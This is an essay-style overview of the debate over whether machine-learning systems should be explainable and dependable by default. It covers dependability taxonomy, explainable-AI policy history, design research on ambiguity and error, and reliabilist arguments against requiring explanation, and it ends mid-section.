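# Should machine-learning systems be explainable and dependable by default?

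## What explainability and dependability mean, and how they became default goals

People commonly expect machine-learning systems to be explainable and dependable. A system is explainable when someone can account for its outputs in terms its audience understands. It is dependable when the people who rely on it have good reason to, which in practice means that it rarely goes wrong and very rarely goes badly wrong. Since about 2016, governments, standards bodies and technology companies have included both properties in their principles for artificial intelligence, and many engineers consider them part of doing the job properly.

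Some design researchers think the goals of explainability and dependability rule out kinds of system that would be worth having. Some philosophers think a good enough test record makes explanation unnecessary. A fair amount of the disagreement over these goals depends on what people mean by the two words and how strong a demand they are making.

### How a model becomes a black box

A model is the function that a machine-learning system has learned from data and uses to turn inputs into outputs. Take a lender who wants to predict which applicants will repay. The lender collects, say, 200,000 past loans, each with the borrower's income, debts and payment history and a note of whether the borrower repaid. The developers choose a general form for the function, with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. In one of the simplest forms, logistic regression, the estimated probability of repayment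 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈.

The x's are eight facts about the applicant, and b and the w's are the parameters. Training starts from arbitrary parameter values. The computer calculates p for a batch of past loans, compares the results with what the borrowers did, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the shifts stop helping. The developers then test the model on loans they held back from training, because a model that has memorised its examples will do well on them but badly on other loans.

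Nobody in this process writes a rule about who should get a loan. Developers choose the model's design and the setting in which it learns, but they typically do not set the values of particular parameters, as Jessica Newman points out in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. This hardly matters for a model with eight weights, since a loan officer can read them. A large neural network can have billions, arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding into the next. Anyone with access can print out every number, and the arithmetic is simple, but no single number corresponds to anything a lender would recognise as a reason. The patterns in the network also need not resemble the ones a person would use. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, give the example of image classifiers that go wrong when someone adds noise too faint for a human to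 see.

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. The usual cause is complexity, but even a simple formula is a black box if a lender keeps it secret.

### Explainability and its neighbours

One way to make a system explainable is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly. *What explainable AI is, why it matters* lists linear and logistic regression, decision trees and other simple rule-based systems. A points score is simpler still. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 600 points, subtracts 40 for each late payment in the past two years, subtracts 60 if debts exceed 40% of income, and approves anyone with 560 or more. An applicant with two late payments and modest debts scores 520 and is refused. The rules that produced the refusal also explain it, since they show that with only one late payment the applicant would have scored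 560 and been approved.

The alternative is to keep the black box and explain its output afterwards with a separate method, which is called a post hoc explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe one family of such methods, which run experiments on the model. In the lender's case, a program would rerun the network many times with small changes to the applicant's income, debts and other details, then fit a simple formula to the results. The applicant sees this formula, which is a second model. Its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network actually computed, can be good or poor.

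Transparency often means disclosure. *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2025) describes it as giving people inside or outside an organisation access to information about an algorithm so that they can evaluate it, whereas explainability concerns whether a human can understand the algorithm's outcomes. A system can have either one without the other. As the philosopher Robbins (2019) observes in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, a company can be open about its training data and still be unable to explain any particular decision. Similarly, a lender could publish every parameter of a large network and explain almost nothing about its decisions. Conversely, a company can understand its own hand-coded rules and choose to keep them secret.

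The definition of explainability refers to an audience, and people who agree on the goal often have different audiences in mind. Newman contrasts a developer, who may want a dashboard showing how the model behaves in hypothetical situations, with a person with a credit score, who may only want to know that a late payment lowered the score. Robbins argues that if the purpose is to keep a human in control, the explanation should go to the person using the system. A loan officer who learns that a high ratio of debt to income counted against an application can tell whether the ratio was high enough to justify a refusal, but the applicant usually cannot.

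Robbins thinks people who ask for an explanation want the considerations that bore on a particular decision, so that someone can check them and overrule the result if they were bad. McDermid and colleagues caution that technical methods of explanation supply less than this. These methods can show which inputs carried the most weight, but not whether the weighting was right. Checking that requires going back to the people who chose the data and decided when the model was good enough.

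### Dependability

The standard vocabulary for dependability comes from computer engineering and is older than the present wave of machine learning. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave two definitions of dependability. The original is the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". The alternative is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or severe than is acceptable. They added the alternative because every real system sometimes fails, and engineers need a criterion for when such a system still counts as dependable.

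Dependability on this account has five attributes:

- availability, or readiness for correct service;
- reliability, or continuity of correct service;
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system;
- maintainability, the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

The attributes of dependability can conflict. A system that halts whenever something looks odd may be safer, but it is less available. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness, a secondary attribute, as dependability with respect to external faults. For a learned model, robustness means continuing to work correctly when inputs are disturbed or differ from the training data.

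In this scheme, a fault can lead to an error, and an error to a failure. Suppose a programmer at the lender forgets that some applicants enter their monthly income and others their yearly income. This mistake is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as everyone enters yearly figures. When an applicant enters a monthly figure, the fault becomes active and produces an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. The error may go no further, because a later step may overwrite the value or the score may not depend on it. It becomes a failure if it reaches the output and a creditworthy person is refused. The wrong score is then a fault in the bank's larger lending process, where it can cause further errors and failures. Engineers can intervene at any stage by preventing faults, removing them, or tolerating them, which means keeping the resulting errors from causing failures.

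All of this presupposes an idea of correct service, which Avižienis and colleagues define as service that implements the system's function, as described in a functional specification. Conventional safety-critical software fits this definition well enough, since engineers write down requirements, refine them through design and code, and check the result against them at each stage. A learned model has no such document. McDermid and colleagues explain that developers usually train the model on data that represent the problem, measure its performance against criteria such as the number of false positives, and repeat the process until they are satisfied. They also note that current standards give no basis for assuring systems built this way.

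The chain then becomes hard to apply at several points. No specification states what score this particular applicant should have received. The lender can only check the score against what happened later, and if it refused the applicant, it never finds out whether they would have repaid. Faults are also hard to locate. If the network misjudges a self-employed plumber, the training procedure may have run exactly as intended, with no faulty line of code to point to. The developers have also accepted some errors in advance. A team that releases a model with 95% accuracy knows that about one output in twenty will be wrong, so a single wrong output is consistent with what the team set out to build.

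The 2004 scheme partly covers this problem. Avižienis and colleagues allow for specification faults, where a system does what its specification asks and the result is still unacceptable, and they concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable". They treat such cases as a complication, but with learned models these cases are closer to the norm. The definition in terms of acceptable frequency and severity still works, because it applies to a record of many outputs and does not require a ruling on each one. But someone has to decide what is acceptable, and for which people and conditions.

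### Four models for one lender

Suppose the lender's directors ask, for dependability, that no more than 4 in 100 approved loans go bad in any quarter. For explainability, they ask that a loan officer be able to tell any applicant which facts moved the score and by how much. Both tests are cruder than a real lender would want. The directors could then encounter any of the following cases.

A lender uses a points-based scorecard that its analysts refit every year. The system is explainable because the loan officer can read the card aloud, and dependable because bad loans stay between 3 and 4 in 100 for six years, including a recession year.

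Another branch copies a points score from a lender whose customers mostly drew steady salaries. Many of the branch's applicants do seasonal work, and the score is no use for judging them. Bad loans run at 2 in 100 one quarter and 9 in 100 the next. The officer can still explain every point, even to applicants who were wrongly refused, so the system is as explainable as before, but it is not dependable.

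At head office, a neural network takes in 400 facts about each loan applicant. Staff retrain it when they see the incoming data change, and bad loans stay under 3 in 100 every quarter, so the system is dependable. It is not explainable, because nobody can say what counted against a given applicant.

A competitor uses a similar network that is neither explainable nor dependable. The competitor trains it once, on fourteen months of data from an economic boom, and doesn't monitor or retrain it. When a credit bureau starts sending missing entries as zeros, the scores drift, and the competitor finds out a year later from the unpaid loans.

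So neither property implies the other, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. But explanations can help people find faults. An analyst who read the copied card with the branch's customers in mind might have seen the trouble before anyone lent money. Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most used them internally, where engineers ran sanity checks and looked for spurious correlations. Someone may want explainability only to make a system dependable, or may want it for the sake of the person who is refused. An argument against one of these reasons may not apply to the other.

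### Requirement, default or choice

People who say that a system should be explainable, or dependable, may be making demands of quite different strength.

If a requirement is absolute, no system that lacks the required property may be used. The writer James Bridle, whom Robbins quotes, proposed an extra law of robotics of this kind, requiring any intelligent machine to be able to explain itself to humans. The Public Voice, a coalition set up by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, likewise claims that all individuals have a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them.

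A default goal is weaker. People presume that the property is required, and anyone who wants to leave it out must justify doing so. The checklist in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, works roughly like this. The ICO does not forbid black boxes, but an organisation that uses one should be able to confirm that it has considered the risks, that the use and its own capacity support the choice, and that it has considered which supplementary interpretation tools would be suitable.

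A case-by-case choice involves no presumption. The designer asks whether the property would do any good in the particular use. Robbins comes close to this position on explanation. He thinks a decision needs explaining because of the harm it could do, not because of the kind of thing that makes it. He doubts that the various principles were meant to cover every AI system, but finds that their wording either does so or leaves the scope unclear.

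According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether dependability requires reliability or safety depends on the application, and an unjustifiably high requirement is itself a fault. Their example is a replacement for the US air traffic control system. The original contract allowed a complete outage of 3 seconds a year, and the 1994 contract relaxed this to 5 minutes. They do insist that somebody state how often, and how badly, the system may fail.

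The dispute is mainly about defaults. Almost everyone accepts that some systems should explain themselves and that others, such as chess programs, need not. A default determines what happens when nobody has argued either way, and who has to make the argument. Requiring explainability or dependability by default suits a field where exceptions are rare or where wrongly leaving the property out does great harm. If exceptions are common, and people with good reasons for them are unlikely to get a hearing, the same default could do considerable unnoticed harm.

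### How the goals became official

Dependability had a shared vocabulary before explainability did. In 1980 two professional bodies in fault-tolerant computing formed a joint committee on concepts and terminology. A synthesis followed in 1985 and a book in five languages in 1992, and the 2004 paper builds on both.

Explainability became a separate goal when AI systems could no longer show how they reached their conclusions. Early systems worked by logical inference and could print a trace of their steps, though Gunning and Aha note that these traces fell short of what users needed and that the systems were too brittle for the real world. The learned models that replaced them performed far better but offered no trace. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, drew up a programme on explainable AI in 2015, and Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report in *DARPA’s Explainable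 AI (XAI) program* that the research ran from 2017 to 2021. By DARPA's definition, an explainable system should explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Eleven teams worked on techniques and interfaces while another studied the psychology of explanation. The programme started from the belief that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable, which Gunning and Aha illustrated with a graph they called notional.

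Statements of principle multiplied over the same years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for transparent AI in 2016, and Google promised "relevant explanations" in 2018. In April 2019 a group of experts presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The group said trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. According to PANELFIT, a European project that produced guidance on the law and ethics of information technology, the group wanted those concerned to be able to ask how a system reaches its decisions when it seriously affects people's lives, and to get a prompt answer suited to what they know. The group accepted that making systems explainable might reduce their accuracy. It treated explanation as the default, and where a black box could not be explained, it fell back on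 substitutes such as traceability and auditing.

A month later ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and in June the G20 reused its wording on explanation. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the others. By March 2025 ETSI had published a European technical specification for engineers, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025).

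In 2019 the OECD's members asked those who build and run AI systems to provide meaningful information, appropriate to the context, that would enable people affected by a system to understand the outcome. Since a revision in May 2024, the OECD has asked for plain information about the data, factors or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". It attached no such condition to the next item, information that lets people harmed by an output challenge it. Nor did it attach one to the central demand of its principle on robustness, security and safety, that systems function appropriately throughout their lifecycle, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and not pose unreasonable risks. Under the OECD's terms, an organisation can therefore argue that an explanation would be impractical or pointless, but to defend a system that often fails, it would have to argue about what "appropriately"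 and "unreasonable" mean.

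## The design argument: ambiguity and error as things to design with

Under official principles such as the OECD's, it is a flaw in a system if people cannot tell what its output means or if the output is wrong. Some researchers in human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers and how to design for them, have doubted parts of this for more than twenty years. They started with ambiguity in interactive devices generally and later turned to machine learning.

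### Ambiguity as a resource

Gaver, Beaver and Benford (2003) argued in *Ambiguity as a resource for design* that ambiguity, which designers usually learn to remove, can also be worth adding. They defined it as openness to several interpretations and located it in the relationship between a person and an artefact. For example, a blurred smudge on a photograph becomes ambiguous only when someone looks at it and could take it for either a bird or a thumbprint.

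If a device's output comes with an exact explanation of what it means, the user can do little except believe it or not. When the meaning is left open, users have to work it out, and people with different lives can reach different answers that suit them. Ambiguity can also make technical limitations useful, because people's interpretations fill in what the technology misses.

Gaver and colleagues distinguished three types of ambiguity. Ambiguity of information comes from how an artefact presents its data, which may be vague or suspiciously precise. Ambiguity of context arises when something turns up where its usual meaning doesn't fit, as with Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal exhibited as a sculpture. Ambiguity of relationship leaves people unsure or uneasy about their own role.

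They also listed ten tactics for producing these effects. A fitness tracker can illustrate three of them. One tactic is to use imprecise representations to emphasise uncertainty. A designer could replace the heart-rate figure with cloth that slowly changes colour as the wearer becomes aroused. *How to Design with Ambiguity* (Di Lodovico, Houben and Colombo, 2025) describes a garment called the Hint Shirt that works roughly this way. Another tactic is to over-interpret data to encourage speculation, so the tracker might display a message, based on the same heart rate, that the wearer is in love. A third is to introduce disturbing side effects to question responsibility, so the tracker might offer to forward the reading to the wearer's employer.

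Researchers tried the idea in a real home with the Home Health Horoscope. According to Northumbria University's *Home Health Horoscope* page, they interviewed the residents of a house in north London and then installed about half a dozen sets of sensors. One monitored the door between the kitchen and living room, because the residents closed it only for private conversations. Software used the readings to estimate how busy, happy or fragmented the household was, matched these estimates to sentences from newspapers, and printed a daily horoscope. A few sensors cannot establish whether a family is happy, but the hypothesis in *Enhancing Ubiquitous Computing with User Interpretation* was that they did not need to, because the residents would supply the missing knowledge. Designers could then deliberately use crude sensors to protect privacy.

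Designing with ambiguity doesn't always work. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Gaver, Bowers and colleagues reported on a sensor-based home system that was meant to prompt interpretation but failed to. They compared it with more successful deployments and grouped the "symptoms of failure" under four themes: engagement, reference, accommodation, and surprise and insight. Nova (2009), in *Causes and symptoms of failures*, identifies the device as a home health monitor and lists a general difficulty in mapping sensor input to output among the causes. People who build ambiguous systems therefore need a way to tell whether one works. Accuracy isn't a suitable criterion, but if residents are indifferent to the output and stop looking at it, something has gone wrong.

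### Uncertainty inside the model

Machine learning gave designers a new source of imprecision. In *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2021) start from uncertainty, a property of the computation that comes in two kinds. Data uncertainty is noise in the examples or the inputs. If two loan applicants have identical records and only one repays, no model using only those records can distinguish them. Model uncertainty is doubt about which model fits. Two networks may do equally well on the lender's test loans but give different predictions for a self-employed plumber, because the data contained few people like him. In *Prototyping with Uncertainties*, Giaccardi, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2024) draw a similar line between chance, as in a coin toss, and ignorance, which more data might reduce.

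Uncertainty and ambiguity can occur separately. If the lender's network estimates a 51% chance of repayment and the loan officer's screen shows only "approve", the computation is very uncertain but the result is unambiguous to the officer. Ambiguity can also exist without any computation, as in a newspaper horoscope.

Benjamin and colleagues accept that engineers often have good reason to reduce or explain uncertainty, but they object that designers have rarely done anything else with it. They reinterpreted four existing design projects to explore what else might be possible, and developed three concepts from them.

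The general concept is thingly uncertainty. A thermometer's maker fixes how it responds to its surroundings, but a device with a learned model works from probabilities, so its response varies with what it has learned and the threshold at which it acts. The other two concepts describe particular effects of this uncertainty.

Pattern leakage occurs when the patterns in a model alter the world the model is supposed to represent. A home security camera trained to detect people may also register the neighbour's visitor, or a portrait painted on a delivery van, and whoever receives the alert will act as if a person had been there. In one design fiction, crowdworkers look at potentially harmful images while wearing a headset that reads P300 signals, spikes in brain activity that indicate recognition. A platform then uses their brainwaves to moderate content. The developers trained the detector on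 controlled laboratory stimuli, so in ordinary use it might mistake other brain activity for a P300. Those false detections would then determine what other people see.

Futures creep is the way predictions change how people experience the present. The Highwater Pants are cycling trousers whose legs shorten when the rider enters an area where forecasts show the sea rising within 30 to 50 years. Riders looked for the edges of these areas, and one reflected on how different the city would be without its waterfront parks. The Morse Things are sets of three household bowls that wake from time to time and exchange messages in audible Morse code. Each bowl learns when it is likely to reach the most other bowls and adjusts its waking time. The people who lived with the bowls for six weeks wondered when one would next send a message.

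These concepts are suggestive, but there is little evidence that uncertainty itself produced the effects they describe. The trousers have only two positions, and their designers enlarged the danger zones to give riders more to think about. A rider's sense of standing on a threshold therefore depended a good deal on a boundary the designers drew. For someone buying a house, the same enlarged zone would be an error. The brainwave story presents uncertainty less favourably than the theory built on it does. Its workers worry about recognition errors and hold their eyelids open to get through more images, and for them a leaking pattern is a hazard of the job.

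### Nine artworks

In *Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity*, Sivertsen, Salimbeni and colleagues (2024) brought together work on ambiguity and uncertainty. They explicitly challenged dependability and explainability, and looked to artists for alternatives.

Three of the paper's five authors, who have both studied and made AI art, gathered projects whose artists had published a technical description. Each judged separately which of Gaver's types and tactics a work used, and all five discussed the differences until they agreed. They settled on nine works from 2017 to 2022. Three authors then read the works and their documentation closely, as a critic reads a text, to find where in the machine-learning process the ambiguity came from. They relied on websites, images and video for most of the works, but two of them had visited one, *Poison*, which Sivertsen had helped to make.

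Several artists created ambiguity through the training data. *ImageNet Roulette* (2019), by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, was an app that drew a green box around each face in photographs people uploaded and attached labels. Its model was trained on part of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures that computer-vision researchers use heavily. ImageNet's compilers took their categories from WordNet, a database of words, assuming that every concept in it could and should have pictures. The categories for people therefore included slurs and criminal records as well as occupations. Such a classifier can only assign categories it has learned, and this one had no category for things that can't be judged from a face. It labelled Hillary Clinton a flute player and Barack Obama a forger in a well-known photograph of the White House Situation Room. Other people got "rape suspect" or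 a racial insult.

The artists wanted viewers to doubt that computer vision is neutral. Giaccardi and colleagues note that Crawford and Paglen's accompanying essay, *Excavating AI*, drew a rebuttal from a critic named Lyons about what the original datasets were for. Their original purpose matters for judging how much of the absurdity came from the datasets and how much from their new use.

Other artists assembled their own data. For *Machine Bias*, Nushin Isabelle Yazdani trained a model on photographs of US prison inmates and had it generate the "future faces of prisoners", as a comment on predictive policing.

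*Poison* (2021), an installation at the MUNCH museum in Norway, covered three walls of a room with projections of Edvard Munch's "Green Room" paintings, and the perspective shifted as visitors moved. Its makers built three-dimensional renderings of the painted room and used style transfer, which redraws one image in the manner of another, to make them look like Munch's work. Engineers would normally use the best-fitting version of a model, but the makers chose one from earlier in training. This version was still underfitted, meaning it had not yet captured the patterns in its data accurately, and it produced fuzzy, ever-shifting pictures that never settled into a clear copy of the paintings. The makers thought this suited Munch, whose motifs are already ambiguous.

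Mario Klingemann did something comparable in *The Butcher's Son* with upscaling, which normally turns a small image into a sharper, larger one. He left room for errors and ended up with a painterly figure with an obscure face and partly missing limbs.

A model can also produce ambiguity when someone applies it to things it was never trained on. Engineers generally try to match the training data to the conditions of use, but Memo Akten did not do this in *Learning to See* (2017). He used generative adversarial networks trained on pictures of waves, flowers or fire. In this kind of system, an image generator learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. Akten then fed the networks live video of a table with ordinary objects on it. A network trained only on waves turns whatever it receives into waves, so a hand holding a phone charger over a yellow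 cloth becomes surf on a beach, in roughly the same composition.

For *in transitu*, the artist Ada Ada Ada, a trans woman, regularly submits photographs of her bare torso and face to five commercial gender-recognition systems. Two systems classified one photograph as male, one of them with 57% confidence. The other three classified it as female or feminine, two of them with confidence above 95%.

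Sivertsen and colleagues derive a fourth type of ambiguity from these cases, ambiguity of process, in which people wonder how a thing was made as well as what it means. They also note that designers in industry often receive a finished model and can only decide what to build around it, whereas the artists made creative choices about data, training and use.

### The case against assuming dependability

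The argument about errors runs roughly as follows:

1. No one can eliminate uncertainty from machine learning, so systems that use it will make some errors.
2. Artists have made errors and shortcomings part of what gives a work its value.
3. Designers of everyday products can also put errors to use, especially at home and in play.
4. Designers should therefore explore ways of exposing and using errors instead of always trying to hide them.

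To support the claim about everyday products, Sivertsen and colleagues cite recordings of family dinners where people found humour in the failures of voice assistants such as Alexa, and games in which players hunt for a model's mistakes. They also cite findings that people who see a system's errors form a more accurate idea of how it works. They concede that dependability is important in many applications, including safety-critical systems and others that could harm people, such as credit checks, so their argument gives the lender no reason to loosen its limit on bad loans.

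The premise that errors are inevitable is correct, but people who want dependability, including the engineers who wrote the 2004 taxonomy, already accept it. A system also doesn't have to express its uncertainty ambiguously, though Sivertsen and colleagues call ambiguity the most fitting way to represent it. The lender could print "51%, based on few similar applicants". *Against Ambiguity*, which is about communication within design teams, argues more generally that people should express uncertain and provisional ideas as clearly as possible. This seems right wherever someone has to act on the uncertainty, though the argument is weaker in a gallery.

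*Poison* shows that an underfitted model can be the right one to use, but nine artworks cannot show how often this is true or whether it holds for products. The study selected works to cover a wide range of ambiguity tactics, so its finding that ambiguity was essential to all nine is unsurprising. It did not examine audiences. It also drew mainly on established artists and recognised venues, and acknowledges that a larger collection might reveal more techniques. Museum visitors come to interpret things and lose nothing if a picture stays ambiguous, but someone who asks a kitchen speaker to set a timer while cooking dinner needs it to do exactly that.

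"Home and play" is also only a rough guide to where errors are harmless. A misheard song request at dinner is funny, but a misheard medication reminder in the same room could be dangerous. Whether an error is harmless depends on its consequences for people, which often can't be determined from the product's category.

Another difficulty is that an artist who uses an error may be relying on a dependable process to produce it. The projections in *Poison* had to follow visitors around the room and stay blurred in the right way. If the system had locked up or started producing crisp copies of Munch, the museum would have had a fault to fix. Sivertsen and colleagues themselves say that the models in *Learning to See* "consistently generate pretty visuals". If correct service means doing what the system is for, these works deliver it, even though they would be inaccurate by a photographer's standards.

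Children seem to find it natural to design with error. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build chatbots. Some of those aged 10 to 13 deliberately made bots that gave wrong answers, and still called the bots trustworthy because they did what they were built to do. The researchers also wanted the children to meet false answers, and needed a reliable way to produce them. They built a mechanism that rewrote some replies to be fluent but wrong whenever a child's instructions for the bot were poor, and tested beforehand that the errors were plausible.

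Not every artist has this much control. In *Latent Terrain* (2026), four artist-researchers made musical works with neural audio autoencoders, models that compress sound into a compact code and rebuild it. One spoke of "learning to deal with the unpredictability", and their intentions took shape as they found out how the model responded. Crawford and Paglen likewise chose the kind of error their app would make, but not the insult a particular visitor received. Dependability in these cases is partial, because the artist needs the system to run and stay within some range but wants surprises within that range.

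This suggests that the artworks undermine the assumption that correct service always means the closest match to a set of right answers, which is narrower than the assumption Sivertsen and colleagues name. They do less to undermine the idea that a system should reliably do what people want from it.

The narrower point still matters, because standard training builds that assumption in. Engineers pick a measure of error and reduce it, often before a designer joins the project. No one has to defend the choice, and no one considers the blurrier model that might have suited the purpose better. A default can do harm in this way even if everyone would agree to an exception when asked. Sivertsen and colleagues propose bringing designers into decisions about data and training, which would help whether or not one shares their enthusiasm for error.

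Recent work with creative professionals gives some support to treating ambiguity and error as things to design with. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) describes false or unexpected output as a source of new ideas for designers, but also says developers should minimise it for the sake of accuracy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, however, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for producing diagrams, with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, and found that the more errors people saw, the less they used it. That may be a sensible response, but it gives companies a reason not to expose their products' mistakes.

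### The case against assuming explanation

Sivertsen and colleagues put their thoughts on explanation largely as questions. Set out as an argument, they come to this:

1. Ambiguity can prompt critical reflection and deeper engagement.
2. Leaving a system unexplained, or making it more enigmatic still, makes it more ambiguous, so people have to interpret it for themselves and may come to question its reliability and biases.
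3. People already tend to rely on AI too much, and explanations might strengthen their belief in its ability to decide.
4. Unexplained systems may therefore provoke more critical thought than explained ones.

They add that a conspicuously overconfident system might have the same effect, since excessive precision is also one of Gaver's sources of ambiguity.

The artworks do not fit this argument well, because most of them come with explanations. *ImageNet Roulette* does not explain why one face was labelled "flute player" and another "forger", but it does show where the words came from and what sort of categories the model had, and its makers published an essay about the dataset. A viewer who concludes that the labels are arbitrary has learned something true about how the system works. In the terms used for the lender, this is closer to transparency about the training data than to an explanation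 of one decision, but it still makes the work not very enigmatic.

*Machine Bias* depends on explanation even more. As Sivertsen and colleagues point out, the generated faces alone do not reveal any connection to predictive policing, so the audience has to be told about the prison photographs. *in transitu* may be the best case for the argument, since it gives no reasons for any of its five verdicts and the contradictions alone are enough to raise doubts. But those doubts arise because the artist put the five answers side by side. A person who received only one of them, with 99% confidence attached, would not have had that prompt to doubt it.

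The way the authors chose the works made this likely. They required a technical description from each artist, and they report that none of the nine works fitted Gaver's tactic "point out things without explaining why", because such descriptions tend to explain the artistic choices too. They therefore have no example of the tactic closest to their conclusion. They also didn't test the conclusion directly, which would mean showing the same work to some visitors with its wall text and to others without it, then seeing which group asked better questions about the model.

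The argument about errors also contains a tension. One reason given for exposing errors is that it helps people form accurate mental models of a system, which is much the same as what DARPA wanted explanations to do. A visible error can be a kind of explanation, and sometimes a better one than a list of weighted inputs.

Whether ambiguous systems make people think harder depends a good deal on the people. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) built a tool for generating design ideas and gave it to six designers for four seven-minute tasks. The same language model supplied the ideas each time, but the tool showed them as normal text, with every second word hidden, one word at a time, or as a cryptic metaphor. Some participants thrived on the ambiguity. One treated the metaphors as a "mini-game", and another found them liberating because she had to come up with her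 own answer. A third picked keywords out of the broken text, as she always did with AI output, and produced the most ideas when given metaphors.

Two participants disliked all of it. One of them was the kind of user that deliberate obscurity was supposed to help, since she had copied the AI's ordinary text verbatim. She rejected every obscured version and kept asking the tool for new output until she got something concrete. The study is tiny, and the metaphors always came last, when people were tired. But her reaction points to a problem with using opacity to fix over-reliance, which is that people who want a direct answer can look for another tool that provides one. Kocaballi and colleagues themselves recommend stating the purpose of such obstacles and letting users switch them off, which means explaining the design even where the output stays obscure.

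Designers may also misjudge how people will read an ambiguous product. Di Lodovico and colleagues ran a two-week workshop in which 60 graduate-level designers applied Gaver's tactics to self-tracking wearables. They analysed the 11 resulting concepts and interviewed 16 participants. Unlike the artists, some teams left things unexplained, by hiding a device's instructions or the link between what it sensed and what it displayed. Many participants found the tactics hard to use because they had been trained to remove ambiguity. Several teams designed a device that was open to interpretation, yet presented storyboards in which an ideal user understood it just as the team intended.

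No users tried these concepts, but Di Lodovico and colleagues compared them with earlier research on ambiguous wearables. Some of that research found benefits, including greater self-awareness and more freedom to decide what one's own data meant. It also found that people may accept a deliberately imprecise display as authoritative and trust it too much. The danger is greatest for designs that exaggerate what a device can detect, which are similar to the overconfident AI that Sivertsen and colleagues suggest. The exaggeration provokes doubt only if viewers recognise it. A gallery setting helps them do so, but a wristband that displays "you are stressed" gives its wearer no such hint.

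The over-reliance premise also leads the argument back to the high-stakes cases its proponents had set aside. They say over-reliance is especially problematic in these cases, so critical thought would be most valuable there. But they also concede that dependability matters in these cases, where a puzzling output could leave someone without a loan or a correct diagnosis. A loan officer who receives an enigmatic score may well think hard about it, but without knowing anything about how the network reached it, the officer has little information to reason from.

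The case for designing with ambiguity is stronger where several readings are legitimate and no one has to act on the right one. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) objects that AI research often treats ambiguity as a quantity to minimise, and that AI interfaces tend to give one authoritative judgement where several would be reasonable. The study uses the parlour game Dixit, in which a player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players guess it. People used cultural references in their clues, while the models mostly described the picture. Ambiguity here is a measurable skill, and a model that had it would be dependable as well as ambiguous, because it would consistently hit the right level.

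### Tool or intelligence

Sivertsen and colleagues end by speculating about what AI is. If it is a tool, they say, it is natural to want it to be explainable, dependable and certain, as people do with other tools. But the field began as an attempt to make machines that mirror human intelligence in some ways, and human thinking is uncertain, unreliable and often impossible to explain, even to oneself. On this view, AI needs to have the same ambiguities if people are to see it as intelligent.

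This is a fair description of what interests artists, but a weak reason to give up either goal. People may be intelligent in spite of their unreliability, and others are still entitled to ask someone to explain a decision, even if that person cannot always do so. The contrast between tools and minds is also the wrong thing to focus on. Whether the lender's network counts as a tool or a mind makes no difference to the applicant it wrongly refuses, and Akten's networks could turn phone chargers into waves under either description.

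## Whether proven reliability makes explanation unnecessary

The design critics question both goals. Another group of critics, mostly philosophers, question only explainability. They think that once a system has proved reliable in tests, people can use it without knowing how it reaches its outputs, even in medicine. Because this argument depends on the system being dependable, it can't be combined with the design critics' argument to make a case against both goals.

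### The argument from a track record

Three works made the argument between 2019 and 2021. The philosopher Alex London made it about medical decisions. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), challenged the widespread belief that machine learning has an important black box problem at all. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, tied the argument to a theory of knowledge. They differ in detail, but a critic of all three, Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, finds a shared idea in them, which comes to this:

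1. People want explanations of a system's outputs as a means of getting correct outputs.
2. Testing can secure correct outputs even if nobody can explain them.
3. If one means secures an end, people do not also need another.
4. So a system that has passed adequate tests does not need to be explainable.

The claim about testing draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not anyone can explain the process. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, illustrate it with a standard example. A novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice was guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert could not say exactly how they recognized the bird. A network trained on millions of bird pictures is in much the same position as the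 expert.

Durán and Jongsma's version is called computational reliabilism. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right because the system gets most doses right. Reliability here means more than a high score. It rests on four indicators, which Durán had earlier worked out with a colleague for computer simulations:

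- verification and validation, in which developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- the judgement of experts.

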